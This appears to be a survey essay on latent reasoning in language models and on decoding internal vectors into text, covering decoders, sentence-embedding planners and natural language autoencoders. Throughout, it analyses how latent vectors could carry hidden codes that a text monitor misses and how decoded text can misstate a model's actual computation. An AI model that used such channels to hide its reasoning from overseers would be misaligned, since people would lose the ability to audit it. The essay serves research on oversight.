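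However, a frozen decoder behind a trainable projector still allows a hidden code, because the projector can ignore part of each vector. Suppose ŷ consists of two numbers, u and v, and the projector passes on only u − v. The vectors (3, 1) and (7, 5) both become 2, so the language model writes the same text for both. But the model that moves the arms receives ŷ itself, and could respond to u + v, which is 4 for the first vector and 12 for the second. The text loss can't remove this difference, because adding the same amount to u and v doesn't change the text. If ŷ had 2,048 numbers and the language model accepted 1,024, any linear projector would ignore at least 1,024 directions.

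Even if the projector ignored nothing, the plan could vary slightly without changing the text, since the language model may write the same sentence for many slightly different inputs. These inputs don't have to correspond to real words, whereas the inputs to the frozen image generator in De-Diffusion do. In *X-Planner*, only the reference text determines which words go with which plan.

Only the text loss currently trains these vectors in *X-Planner*, so there is little reason for a code to develop. That would change if designers also trained the vectors to improve the robot's performance, just as most latent reasoning methods train theirs to improve the final answer.

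*Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model both to reason in vectors and to write out what the vectors contain, without a separate decoder. The loss is the sum of the error in the answer and the error in the written reasoning. When the model decodes its vectors, it gets a prompt to write out the reasoning but not the original question or image, so the content of the text must come from the vectors or from the model's general knowledge.

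Heima, an earlier system, trains a separate decoder for each of three kinds of text: a summary of the question, a description of the image, and the reasoning. Each of its decoders had 8 billion parameters, while this method used a single model with 3 billion for all three. On BLEU-4, here on a scale from 0 to 100, the single model scored 20.0 for summaries and Heima scored 15.9. For image descriptions, the scores were 18.4 and 12.8. Sharing the weights made little difference to the reasoning, which matters most for checking how a model reached its answer. The single model scored 10.9 or 11.4 for reasoning, depending on how often training used each kind of text, and Heima scored 11.2.

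### Keeping latent steps from collapsing

Without a text loss, latent vectors can collapse, becoming nearly alike whatever the step or problem. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* cites several studies that found such vectors were overly similar and had little effect on the answer. In *CoLT*, Hu, Qin and colleagues (2026) report that simply forcing a model to reason in vectors tends to make the vectors meaningless and training unstable.

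A decoder works against collapse if it reads each vector separately. Suppose a model uses three vectors for the three steps of Carmen's problem. If the vectors are identical, they don't indicate which step the decoder should write. At best, the decoder can give each step a probability of one third, for a loss of ln 3, or about 1.1, per step. Making the vectors different can bring this loss close to zero.

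The protection is weaker if the decoder reads all three vectors together, because the first vector could hold the entire solution and the others nothing. This is one reason to supervise every step, as the earlier method SIM-CoT does with an auxiliary decoder. Hu and colleagues credit this decoder with stabilising the latent states and preventing collapse. They compared the methods using the same 8-billion-parameter model, and SIM-CoT averaged 74.0% on eight sets of questions about images, while CODI averaged 70.8%.

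CoLT, their own method, averaged 79.1%. It reasons in three vectors and trains them with the help of a small decoder, which has 0.6 billion parameters and isn't needed to answer questions. CoLT adds three losses to the error in the answer:

- The forward loss is a text loss. The decoder reads a vector and has to write the next step of the reasoning.
- The backward loss goes from text to vectors. The decoder reads a written step, and its hidden state should point in the same direction as the corresponding latent vector.
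- The internal loss trains a small network to predict each latent vector from the one before.

The table gives average accuracy on four of the eight sets.

| Losses in addition to the answer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 63.6 |
| Forward | 68.0 |
| Backward | 69.3 |
| Internal | 65.8 |
| Forward and backward | 71.9 |
| Forward and internal | 70.2 |
| Backward and internal | 71.3 |
| All three | 74.8 |

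On the same four sets, the underlying model averages 63.9% when it answers directly and 72.6% when it reasons in writing. Vectors trained only on the answer were therefore no better than answering directly, which fits the account of collapse. However, Hu and colleagues use only accuracy and a few decoded examples to infer that the losses make the vectors meaningful. Measuring how similar the vectors are across steps and problems, with and without each loss, would be a more direct test.

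The result for the backward loss is also hard to explain. In the published formula, this loss sends no gradient to the latent vectors, so it can train only the decoder. When it is the only extra loss, nothing connects the decoder to the model that answers the questions, so it shouldn't affect accuracy, but accuracy rose by 5.7 points. Either the researchers' code differs from the formula or the gain has another cause, which could have affected the other rows too.

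Two further experiments suggest that neither a powerful decoder nor a long chain of vectors is necessary. Replacing the small decoder with one of 8 billion parameters raised the average only from 74.8% to 75.4%. Using eight vectors instead of three lowered it to 73.4%.

*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* instead introduces discrete latent reasoning (DLR), which restricts each step to one of 10,000 codes. To create the codes, the researchers turn written solutions into images of text, and a visual encoder compresses each image into a short sequence of vectors. The system then replaces each vector with the nearest code, and a decoder learns to recover the original text. A language model then learns to produce the codes as if they were words. Because the codes for each training solution are known in advance, the model can train on all positions at once, whereas continuous vectors often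 have to be computed one after another.

Codes can also collapse, meaning that the system uses only a few of them. To avoid this, the researchers choose the initial codes by clustering vectors from real solutions and add random noise before selecting the nearest code. Accuracy rose as they increased the vocabulary from 2,500 codes to 10,000, then levelled off. They attribute the plateau to underused codes.

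The limited vocabulary also restricts how much hidden information the codes can carry. Each choice among 10,000 codes carries at most 13.3 bits (log₂ 10,000). DLR uses about 6.5 codes for a school mathematics problem, so the whole chain can carry roughly 86 bits. A single vector of 2,048 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, could in principle hold 32,768 bits. Some of DLR's 86 bits could still encode information that the decoder doesn't express.

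### Training without the text loss

Removing the text from training is the best way to test how it affects performance. The table shows accuracy with and without one part of training that encourages readable text.

| Method and test | What the researchers removed | Accuracy with it (%) | Accuracy without it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, GSM8k | The only text loss | 35.0 | 34.0 |
| Zhao and colleagues, six sets of image questions | The only text loss | 63.7 | 61.5 |
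| Zhao and colleagues, GSM8k, two-stage training | The text loss for single steps, used in the first stage | 42.5 | 38.0 |
| Hu and colleagues, four sets of image questions | The forward loss | 74.8 | 71.3 |
| *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, GSM8k | The reward for useful decoded text | 63.3 | 59.6 |

Accuracy was higher with the text in every row, so these experiments show no sign that making vectors readable harms performance. The gains are modest, though. The difference in the first row is 14 of 1,319 problems. On SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems, the same text loss helped more, raising accuracy from 40.3% to 46.3%.

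The two-stage result depends heavily on details of the training. In the first stage, the model has one vector for each written step and has to decode a randomly chosen step from its vector. In the second, it always uses six vectors and decodes the whole solution. Zhao and colleagues chose later steps more often in the first stage. Choosing all steps equally often lowered accuracy on GSM8k from 42.5% to 37.3%, a larger drop than removing the step loss caused. On SVAMP, removing the step loss raised accuracy from 49.7% to 52.7%.

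DLR differs in that text affects its language model only indirectly. While the model learns to produce codes from worked solutions, the decoder's errors aren't used to train it, so the decoder only reads out the codes at this stage. Text has already helped shape the codes, and it matters again when the model trains by reward. The decoder, now frozen, writes out the model's codes as text. A separate frozen language model reads the question and this text and answers, and DLR's model gets an extra reward if that answer is correct.

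This extra reward added 3.7 points on GSM8k, while the rest of the training by reward added 11.6. On MultiArith, an easier set, accuracy was 98.3% with or without it. The separate language model can probably solve many school problems without help, in which case the decoded text hardly matters. That doesn't distort the training much, because the method compares 32 attempts at the same problem and a reward that every attempt receives cancels out. The extra reward therefore affects training only on problems where some texts help the separate model more than others.

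None of these methods matched full written reasoning on school mathematics. DLR scored 63.3%, while a model that wrote about 127 tokens per problem scored 81.2%. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the best latent method scored 42.5% and written reasoning scored 64.1%. When they cut the written reasoning off after six tokens, it scored only 10.3%, so vectors make much better use of a small number of steps than words do.

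On images, the latent methods did better than written reasoning and were much faster. CoLT averaged 79.1% on its eight sets, compared with 75.7% for written reasoning. On one of those sets, it took 0.76 seconds per question instead of 7.71. The model from Zhao and colleagues reached 63.7%, compared with 61.3% for a model trained to write its reasoning, and took 0.81 seconds instead of 7.05 on a set of visual mathematics questions. But their original model averaged 62.9% before this training. With a larger, 7-billion-parameter model, the improvement over the original was only 0.1 points.

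Comparisons between papers are less reliable than these tests within one paper. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* reports that CODI solved 13.3% of GSM8k problems with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, while *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports 54.6% with the same model. Implementation can evidently affect results more than the choice between two methods.

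The higher figure for CODI also exceeds the 42.5% that Zhao and colleagues obtained with a Llama model of that size. They left CODI out of their comparison because it has no way to decode its vectors. That is reasonable for judging readability, but it makes a possible explanation for the gains in accuracy easy to miss. As with Somniloquy's narrator, the text loss may help because of the information in the text, not because it makes the vectors readable. CODI also learns from the written steps, but without a decoder.

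### Several readings of the same plan

Zhao and colleagues found it hard to train a model to decide when to stop reasoning, so theirs always produces a fixed number of vectors. Wang and colleagues' method, PLaT, lets the number vary. A planner produces vectors one at a time, and a decoder with separate weights turns each into at most eight tokens of text. Reasoning stops once the decoder writes an answer. The planner never receives the text, and the decoder receives only the current vector and the tokens it has already written for that vector.

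Unlike the other methods, PLaT gives its answer only as the last part of the decoded text, so the text loss is its only loss. Researchers can't measure the effect of this loss by removing it, because nothing would be left to train the system.

The table shows results for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8k. A problem counts as solved if at least one of the sampled answers is correct.

| Method | 1 sample (%) | 32 samples (%) | 64 samples (%) | 128 samples (%) |
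|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLaT | 36.2 | 68.7 | 75.3 | 80.6 |
| CODI | 54.6 | 69.1 | 71.1 | 72.4 |
| Written reasoning | 50.0 | 86.6 | 90.5 | 93.2 |

PLaT is much less accurate than CODI with a single sample, but overtakes it somewhere between 32 and 64 samples. A problem counts as solved if any sample is correct, which favours varied answers. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has a 99.9% chance of at least one correct answer in 128 attempts. A user needs some way to recognise the correct answer to benefit from this, and Wang and colleagues present PLaT as a source of candidates for another system to check. Written reasoning was better than PLaT at every number of samples.

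The gap was wider on harder problems. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a version of PLaT solved 2.5% with one sample and 44.8% with 128, while written reasoning solved 16.2% and 77.7%. PLaT gained less speed than the image methods did. With GPT-2, it took 238 milliseconds per school problem when it skipped most of the intermediate text, compared with 350 for written reasoning and 101 for Coconut.

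For someone who wants to read a plan, the source of the variety matters more than the scores. PLaT's planner is deterministic, so the same question always produces the same vectors. All the variety comes from the decoder, which samples different texts from the same vector. Wang and colleagues sampled ten solutions for each of 1,319 questions and found an average of 4.6 different texts at each position. A language model judged 4.3 of these compatible with the reference solution. The researchers counted any difference as a new text, so some texts may have differed only in wording.

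In one case, the most probable text for a vector gave the answer −10, but one of the samples gave 10, which was correct. Decoding the vector once would have shown only one of these answers, so a monitor should decode each vector several times and report how often each reading appears. If six samples read "pass the chair on the left" and four read "on the right", the owner would learn that the text is uncertain, but still wouldn't know whether the plan leaves the route open or the decoder is bad at reading it.

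### Steps that the decoder adds

A decoder can also be confidently wrong. In one example from *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, a problem asks for Eliza's weekly pay, but the decoded reasoning is about Ethan. In another, James runs 540 metres, but the decoded text gives 540 miles. The researchers consider these errors inconsequential because the arithmetic is right. The decoder isn't given the question, and a chain of about 86 bits has little room for names and units, so the decoder probably fills them in with words common in such problems.

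This would matter more for the cup robot. The decoder could write out a plan to carry the cup past a child as a plan to carry it past a chair, and the sentence would look just as natural. The owner couldn't tell which words came from the codes and which the decoder supplied. Giving the decoder the question would probably correct many of the names, but would also make it easier for the decoder to solve the problem itself.

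A decoder may be able to do that even without the question. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, Tom sails from 1 to 4 PM at 10 miles per hour and returns at 6 miles per hour, and the model has to work out how long the return takes. The decoded reasoning is correct: 4 − 1 = 3, 3 × 10 = 30, 30 / 6 = 5. But the model's own answer was 2. The vectors may have contained the numbers from the question and some information about what to do with them, and the decoder may have done the arithmetic as it wrote. Writing gives a model many more steps of computation than six vectors do, so the decoded reasoning can be better than the reasoning that produced the answer.

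Zhao and colleagues checked for this problem by having GPT-4o rate, from 0 to 1, how well the decoded reasoning agreed with the model's answers to questions about images. For the version with the highest overall score, the average rating was 0.53 when the answer was correct and 0.24 when it was wrong. They take this difference as evidence that the decoded text reflects the model's reasoning.

The low agreement score for wrong answers could mean that the decoder's text does not reflect the model's reasoning. If it did, the text would often contain the model's mistake and lead to the same wrong answer, so agreement should be high for both correct and wrong answers. A decoder that always wrote a sensible solution would produce the pattern seen in the experiment, because its text would agree with correct answers and disagree with wrong ones. Vocabulary projection did reveal a mistake in Bailey's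 allowance problem, where 140 ranked above the correct 60. Projection has less opportunity to correct the model because it reads one vector at a time and writes no further steps.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning isn't necessarily fully transparent just because a model can decode its vectors. Wang and colleagues warn that PLaT's fluent texts may not describe the computation that led to the answer, and that nobody has verified that the texts are useful for auditing.

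Researchers could plant a mistake to test which steps come from the decoder rather than from the reasoning model's vectors. They could save a frozen copy of the decoder, then retrain the reasoning model to treat a week as six days. The retrained model would answer 120 when asked how many cups a shop sells in a week if it sells 20 a day. If the saved decoder writes "20 × 6 = 120", it must have got the six from the vectors, because nothing in its own training would suggest a six-day week. If it writes "20 × 7 = 140", it has probably supplied the step itself.

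Two checks would make the result easier to interpret. Retraining might change the vectors so much that the old decoder can no longer read them, so the researchers should confirm that it still works on questions that don't involve weeks. The mistake might also arise only when the model turns its vectors into an answer, in which case a decoder that wrote "7" could be describing the vectors correctly. The researchers could test this by inserting the retrained model's vectors into the original model. If the original model then answers 120, the vectors contain the mistake.

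An easier control is to train a second decoder that reads the question but not the latent vectors. If the ordinary decoder gives the correct written steps an average probability of 0.90 per word and the second decoder gives them 0.88, almost all of the first decoder's success could come from knowing how such problems are usually solved. A much larger difference would show that the vectors contain information about the solution that the second decoder couldn't work out from the question. To learn whether the model uses that information to answer, researchers would still need to change the vectors and see whether the text and the answer change together.

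## Planning in a space built from sentence meanings

A decoder for latent reasoning has to learn to read vectors that developed for another purpose. A planner can instead work in a space where each point already stands for a sentence. An encoder turns "The robot is holding a full cup" into a vector, called a sentence embedding, and a decoder turns the vector back into a sentence. A third network plans by predicting the embedding of the next sentence, such as "The robot is passing the chair". If the encoder and decoder stay frozen, training the planner can't change what the points mean.

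### How translation arranges the space

The simplest way to build such a space is to train an autoencoder to rebuild each sentence exactly, but this doesn't guarantee that similar sentences lie close together. Google Brain researchers looked for a better method in *vec2text with Round-Trip Translations* (2022). They wanted a program to make decisions about meaning by choosing vectors, which a decoder would turn into text.

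Synced's *Google Brain’s Vec2Text Models for Sentence Generation Excel in Universality, Diversity, Fluency* (2022) lists four properties the Google Brain researchers wanted in a space of sentence meanings. Every meaning should have a point in the space, and each point should decode to varied wordings. Neighbouring points should decode to similar sentences. No point should be a "hole", meaning one that decodes to something no person would write.

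Their method uses round-trip translation, in which a program translates a sentence into another language and back. "The cup on the counter is full" might return as "There is a full cup on the worktop". The encoder turns the returned version into a vector, and the decoder has to produce the original from it. The decoder can't just copy the words, so the vector is most useful if it holds the meaning both versions share. The network had 250 million parameters and was trained on 400 million sentences. It strongly outperformed both an ordinary autoencoder and a denoising one, which learns to rebuild sentences from damaged copies.

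Round-trip translation works like the paraphraser in Cunningham's note-taking agent, except that researchers use it only while building the space. According to *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026), translation replaces unusual wording with common forms and removes traces of an author's style. The study translated English sentences into Japanese and back because languages unrelated to English tend to give more varied paraphrases.

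Translating through a distant language can also lose meaning. Japanese often doesn't mark plurals, so "The cups are on the table" may come back as "The cup is on the table", and training on many such pairs would teach the encoder to treat the number of cups as a detail of wording. The choice of translator matters too. For chains of translations through languages with a moderate amount of training text, *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports average scores from 94.7 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.8 for Nemotron 3 Nano. *Principled Paraphrase Generation with Parallel Corpora* (2022) avoids generating the intermediate translation. It trains a representation to keep as much information as possible about a sentence's translation and as little as possible about the sentence itself.

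Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot (2023), in *SONAR*, measured how different training objectives change a space. SONAR, which they developed at Meta, represents a sentence in any of 200 languages as a single vector of 1,024 numbers. The loss has three parts:

L = L_translate + α·L_distance + β·L_rebuild

The first part penalises errors in translating a sentence from its vector into another language. The second is the squared distance between the vectors of a sentence and its translation, and the third penalises errors in rebuilding the sentence in its own language.

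The researchers tested whether position reflects meaning by searching for the English sentence nearest to a foreign one. A harder version adds altered copies of the correct English sentence, with a different name, number or causal relation. The table gives BLEU scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for translating and rebuilding sentences, and the error rate on the harder test.

| Training objectives | Translation into English | Rebuilding the same sentence | Search errors (%) |
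|---|---|---|---|
| Translate | 33.2 | 28.6 | 19.6 |
| Translate and rebuild | 17.6 | 94.6 | 65.7 |
| Translate and distance | 31.7 | 27.2 | 14.3 |
| Translate, distance and slight denoising (SONAR) | 32.9 | 32.4 | 15.2 |

With the rebuilding objective, a single vector held nearly all of a sentence's wording, but its position indicated much less about the sentence's meaning, and two-thirds of searches failed. The final version therefore gives rebuilding a weight of only 0.01 and trains the network to rebuild sentences from damaged copies, so that it can't simply copy its input.

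SONAR's low BLEU score for reconstructing sentences exaggerates how much information it loses, because BLEU penalises harmless changes in wording. In one long sentence about diabetes research, SONAR kept every name and title of an institution but changed "cautioned" to "warned" and "early days" to "early stages". The decoder also caused part of the shortfall. When Duquenne and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only the decoder further, the score rose from 32.4 to 41.7, although the sentence vectors were unchanged. They also warn that the score can understate the loss, because a decoder can fill in missing information from what it has learned about language in general.

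### Neighbours that contradict each other

SONAR returned the wrong sentence in 15.2% of searches, or about one in seven. Without the altered copies the rate was 1.4%, so nearly all the errors involved a sentence that differed from the right one in one important way. In this space, "The robot spilled the water because it hit the chair" may lie very close to "The robot hit the chair because it spilled the water". If a planner's prediction is slightly off, it can decode to the wrong sentence, which will still look normal.

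*Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders*, a post on the forum mirror GreaterWrong, shows the same danger without a planner. In one example, SONAR encoded and decoded a paragraph about itself. The original said that one can embed a text in French and decode it in English. The output kept almost every word but swapped the two languages, describing vectors "decoded into French and encoded into English".

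The author also added random noise to SONAR's vectors and found that decoding began to break down when the noise exceeded about half the length of the vector, or when the cosine similarity to the original fell below about 0.9. The two thresholds agree, because independent noise of half the length leaves a similarity of 1/√1.25, or 0.89. These were small, informal tests for visible breakdown. For a planner, it would be more useful to know how much noise it takes to change a number or reverse a relation, which is probably less. Attempts to edit meanings by adding and subtracting vectors mostly failed, which suggests that a planner can't rely on simple directions in the space, such as one from "empty" to "full".

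### Predicting the next sentence

Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues (2024), in *Large Concept Models*, trained a network to write by predicting SONAR embeddings. Their Large Concept Model (LCM) reads the embeddings of the sentences so far and predicts the next one, x̂. SONAR's frozen decoder then turns the prediction into text, in whichever language the user wants. The simplest version minimises the squared distance to the embedding of the sentence that actually came next:

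L = ‖x̂ − x‖²

As when Cunningham's agent rebuilds a state from an incomplete note, this loss favours the average of the possibilities, which may lie in a hole. Suppose the next sentence is equally likely to send the robot left or right of the chair, and the two embeddings lie at −1 and 1 on some axis. Predicting either one gives an average loss of ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, while predicting 0 always gives a loss of 1. The average loss is therefore lowest at the midpoint, although the midpoint may decode to nonsense or to a sentence about something else.

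Barrault and colleagues therefore also tried diffusion, which comes from image generation and gradually turns noise into one of the possible results instead of their average. A later system, *SONAR-LLM*, drops diffusion and measures the loss on the words that SONAR's frozen decoder produces. A midpoint that decodes to nonsense then has a very high loss. A point from which the decoder produces "left" or "right" with equal probability has a loss of only ln 2, or 0.69, for that word, so training no longer favours nonsense. Such a point still leaves the robot's route undecided, which a single decoded sentence would hide. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) instead predicts discrete concepts, which have no points in between. The model's advantage over a comparison model grew as the researchers lengthened the training texts from 512 to 2,048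 tokens.

The LCM showed that prediction in a sentence space can work at scale. Barrault and colleagues trained a version with 7 billion parameters on about 2.7 trillion tokens of text. InfoQ (2025) reports that it did better than Llama 3.1 8B on the XLSum summarisation test, which it had not been trained for. Meta acknowledged that it was still far from matching the best language models of the time.

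This approach handles long sentences poorly. Barrault and colleagues encoded and decoded about 500,000 sentences and found that quality dropped markedly beyond 250 characters, so they split longer sentences into pieces of at most 200. A plan step that names several objects and conditions can easily be longer than that.

### Going through text at every step

A planner in a sentence space can work in two ways. It can pass each predicted vector straight on to the next step, or it can decode the vector into a sentence, encode that sentence again and continue from the result:

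hₜ₊₁ = ĥₜ₊₁ or hₜ₊₁ = E(D(ĥₜ₊₁))

Here ĥ is the prediction, D the decoder and E the encoder. The second way is a text bottleneck without a paraphraser. *Let's Predict Sentence by Sentence* (Hwang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) compared the two ways using GPT-2 in four domains: logic puzzles, common-sense questions, school mathematics and Blocksworld, a block-stacking planning task.

They also compared three kinds of embedding. For a semantic embedding, the encoder reads one reasoning step and the decoder rebuilds it. For a contextual embedding, the encoder reads the question and all the earlier steps, and the decoder writes the next step. The third kind, listed in the table as "anchored", is a contextual embedding trained with an extra loss that pulls it towards the semantic embedding of the same step. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

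| Method | Logic | Common sense | Mathematics | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 76.7 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 36.8 |
| Written reasoning | 77.5 | 35.7 | 43.4 | 84.3 |
| Semantic, through text | 83.6 | 28.5 | 38.9 | 32.9 |
| Semantic, vectors only | 86.0 | 27.5 | 29.6 | 30.8 |
| Contextual, through text | 91.4 | 35.2 | 39.0 | 70.0 |
| Contextual, vectors only | 92.6 | 37.0 | 37.4 | 70.5 |
| Anchored, through text | 79.8 | 40.3 | 37.1 | 76.3 |
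| Anchored, vectors only | 81.6 | 35.5 | 38.3 | 80.8 |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that staying in vectors suits logic and planning, while going through text has modest advantages in common sense and mathematics. Those advantages depend on the kind of embedding. When they went through text, plain contextual embeddings did slightly worse on common sense, and anchored ones did slightly worse on mathematics.

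Text had the clearest benefit for semantic embeddings in mathematics, where accuracy was 9.3 points higher. This is probably because text corrects small errors. If a predicted vector is slightly off the point for "3 × 10 = 30", the decoder may still write that sentence, which the encoder then maps to the exact point. When the researchers added random noise to the vectors, performance held up better with text in both domains they tested, and it fell faster in mathematics than in common sense.

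Using text takes more computation than using vectors alone. With anchored embeddings, the vectors-only version needed 29 billion operations per planning problem, compared with 59 billion for written reasoning. It needed 70 billion instead of 101 billion in logic, 10 instead of 26 in common sense, and 13 instead of 21 in mathematics. Going through text in the planning task took 52 billion operations, which eliminated most of the saving.

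The rows for semantic embeddings matter most for readability. These embeddings come closest to making each point stand for a sentence, and their decoder rebuilt at least 98.5% of steps word for word. Yet they did worse at planning than a model that answered immediately. The contextual embeddings that planned well represent a situation from which a certain sentence should follow, and the decoder may do part of the work of reaching that sentence. Decoders for latent reasoning have the same problem, since they can write a correct step that the vectors didn't contain.

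A hidden code is unlikely in either case. The encoder and decoder were trained on reference solutions and then frozen, so the words could not take on new meanings. Hwang and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning as a next step, which would give the planner an incentive to choose sentences for their effect on later steps.

### Looking between the steps

The same researchers built SentenceLens, which passes hidden states from the planner's intermediate layers to the sentence decoder. This produces whole sentences rather than the single tokens that vocabulary projection would give.

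In their main example, the question is why a hungry person would go fishing, and the options include having fun (B) and catching fish (C). While the model was preparing its first step, layer 19 decoded to a remark about eating and energy, and layer 22 to the idea that hungry people try to relieve their hunger. But the third finished step described fishing as something people do "for fun", and the fourth called it a recreational activity. The model still chose catching fish (C).

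Someone who read only the finished steps would have expected B. Between the third and fourth steps, however, layers 9 and 21 both decoded to "The act of catching fish provides a direct source of food", which does support C. Either the vectors contained this thought and passed it on without the finished sentences expressing it, or the model took its answer directly from the question. GPT-4o rated the decoded chains from 1 to 5. Most scored above 3, but written reasoning scored higher, and the largest weakness was in the soundness of the argument.

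### Allowing only real descriptions

A planner can avoid holes altogether if it replaces every prediction with the nearest real description. Shlomi, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions*, do this in a system called EmbedPlan. A frozen language model embeds a description of the current state, such as a list of which blocks lie on which, and separately embeds an action. Small trained networks compress both to 128 numbers and predict the vector of the next state:

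ĥ = T(h_state, h_action)

EmbedPlan then searches a list of encoded descriptions and returns the one most similar to ĥ. The result is always human-readable text, and its vector becomes the input to the next step.

This replacement greatly improves accuracy over several steps. In Ferry, a puzzle about carrying cars by boat, EmbedPlan identified the correct state among 1,000 candidates 94.2% of the time with the replacement and 68.3% without it. In Logistics, a puzzle about deliveries, the figures were 69.0% and 40.0%. Without the replacement, the vectors evidently drift away from real states quite quickly.

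However, EmbedPlan can choose the right state only if the list of candidates includes it, and it is less accurate with longer lists. In Ferry, its first choice was correct 99.0% of the time with 128 candidates, but only 35.2% of the time with all 46,205 recorded states. Even with the full list, the right state was among its top five choices in 86.9% of cases. A cup robot would need descriptions of every kitchen scene that might follow, including those in which something unexpected breaks.

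Shlomi and colleagues tested generalisation on nine planning domains by counting how often the true next state was among the top five of 128 candidates, for which chance is 3.9%:

| What the test shared with training | True state in the top five (%) |
|---|---|
| The same problems, with different transitions | 99.7 |
| The same domain, with new problems | 54.6 |
| Neither problem nor domain | 6.6 |

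The first drop may overstate the effect of new problems, because the first two rows used different kinds of wrong answers. In the first row, the wrong answers came from the whole domain, and on three domains a method that predicted no change scored 73.7%. In the second row, the wrong answers came from the same problem as the right answer, so they looked more like it. It is harder to discount the last row, which shows that EmbedPlan learned almost nothing it could use in another domain.

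The researchers attribute this to the embeddings, which group descriptions by their surface form. When they kept the small networks the same and changed only how they represented states, the limit depended on the representation. Closeness in meaning may also be the wrong kind of closeness for planning. Picking up block A and picking up block C change the world in the same way, but a good translation has to distinguish A from C.

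On problems it was trained on, EmbedPlan chose the correct Ferry state from 128 candidates 99.0% of the time, compared with 44% for GPT-5.4. The comparison favours EmbedPlan because GPT-5.4 had no training on those problems. EmbedPlan takes about 0.17 milliseconds per transition once the states have embeddings.

### States that fit no sentence

Hwang and colleagues found that anchoring each step to a sentence improved planning but lowered accuracy on the logic puzzles from 92.6% to 81.6%. They suggest that these puzzles benefit from tracking several possibilities at once, which a single sentence can't express. That explanation is uncertain, because Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that latent reasoning models gave nearly the same answers to such puzzles when they had no vectors to reason with.

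The cup robot would often be in a state of this kind. It may predict that the water will stay in the cup in six futures out of ten and spill in the others, while also tracking the tilt of the cup, the speed of its arm and the exact position of the chair. Describing all of this in language takes a long paragraph, but a SONAR vector becomes unreliable after a sentence or two. If designers add unlabelled numbers to hold the rest, part of the state is again unreadable.

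*LaLa-World* (Song, Gu and colleagues, 2026) represents actions in language and states visually. A program turns a robot's numerical commands into phrases such as "move 2 left and 4 up". A small language model takes the phrase and the vectors of recent camera images, and predicts the vector of the next image. Because every robot's actions take the same form, one model can learn from seven collections of recordings, as well as from captioned videos and instructions for editing pictures.

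This single model succeeded in an average of 72.1% of trials across five simulated tests. The best of the older world models, which was trained separately for each domain, averaged 64.6% but did better in one test, a maze. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language, because the two systems also differ in their predictors and training data.

The commands follow fixed templates, so the model might learn to respond to the template without learning what the words mean. Song and colleagues therefore also tested it with reworded actions. If it understands "move 2 left", it should predict the same image for "shift left by 2". They report that adding the videos and picture edits to the training made the model more robust to rewording, which makes sense because people describe visual changes in far more varied language than a template does.

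People can't read the predictions directly, even though they are robust to rewording. A person can read the proposed action, such as moving the cup slightly to the left, but the predicted result is a vector of visual features, and a person would need a separate translator to find out whether it includes a wet carpet.

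## Describing activations in words and rebuilding them from the words

Training a translator for a model's internal vectors usually requires correct descriptions, but nobody knows the correct description for most such vectors. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) instead learn by turning a vector into words and back. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model, the verbaliser, to describe an activation (a vector from inside another language model) in English. A second model, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the vector from the description. The two models correspond to Bricman's T and R, and training rewards them for much the same thing as his distance term does.

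In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), unlike in Bricman's proposal, the model under study stays frozen. It only supplies activations, and training changes the other two models. An NLA therefore describes the model's representations without changing them or affecting its performance. But it does test, on very large models, the idea behind Bricman's loss, which is that if a network can rebuild a state from a text, the text will also describe that state truthfully.

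### From summaries to reconstruction

The activation comes from one position in a text and one layer of the model, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model. The verbaliser is a copy of the model that gets a fixed prompt, with the activation replacing one word's embedding, and writes a description of the activation in four or five short passages. The reconstructor is a shorter copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned linear map with a constant shift converts its last hidden state into an estimate of the activation.

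Plain copies of the model wrote nonsense because they had never received an activation vector as input. For a warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages that broke off at random points and list what a language model must be "thinking about" there to predict the next words. The verbaliser learned to write these lists from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor learned to rebuild the activations from the lists. Claude never saw the activations, so its lists were guesses based on the text.

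In the main stage, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and training favours those that lead to better reconstructions. This is reinforcement learning, which Bricman had also considered because no gradient passes through a choice of words. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. Leaving out some details, the verbaliser maximises

−‖h − R(T(h))‖² − β·KL(T, T₀)

where h is the activation and T₀ is the verbaliser as it was after the warm start. The second term restrains the wording. According to Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, it compares the two verbalisers' probabilities for each next word, which keeps T close to the style it learned from Claude. It doesn't measure whether a sentence is true.

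The reconstruction term doesn't require readable text. In early runs without the warm start, some descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough training would probably produce a hidden code even with the warm start, though they haven't seen this happen.

They measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

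Always guessing the mean gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If the average squared distance from the mean is 0.5 and the average squared error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The warm start typically gives 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached 0.6 to 0.8. FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size takes more steps than the last. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model, raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors.

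Chalnev independently developed a very similar method in *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles*. Its warm start uses nearby-word prediction and questions about a model's behaviour, instead of summaries.

### A rhyme planned in advance

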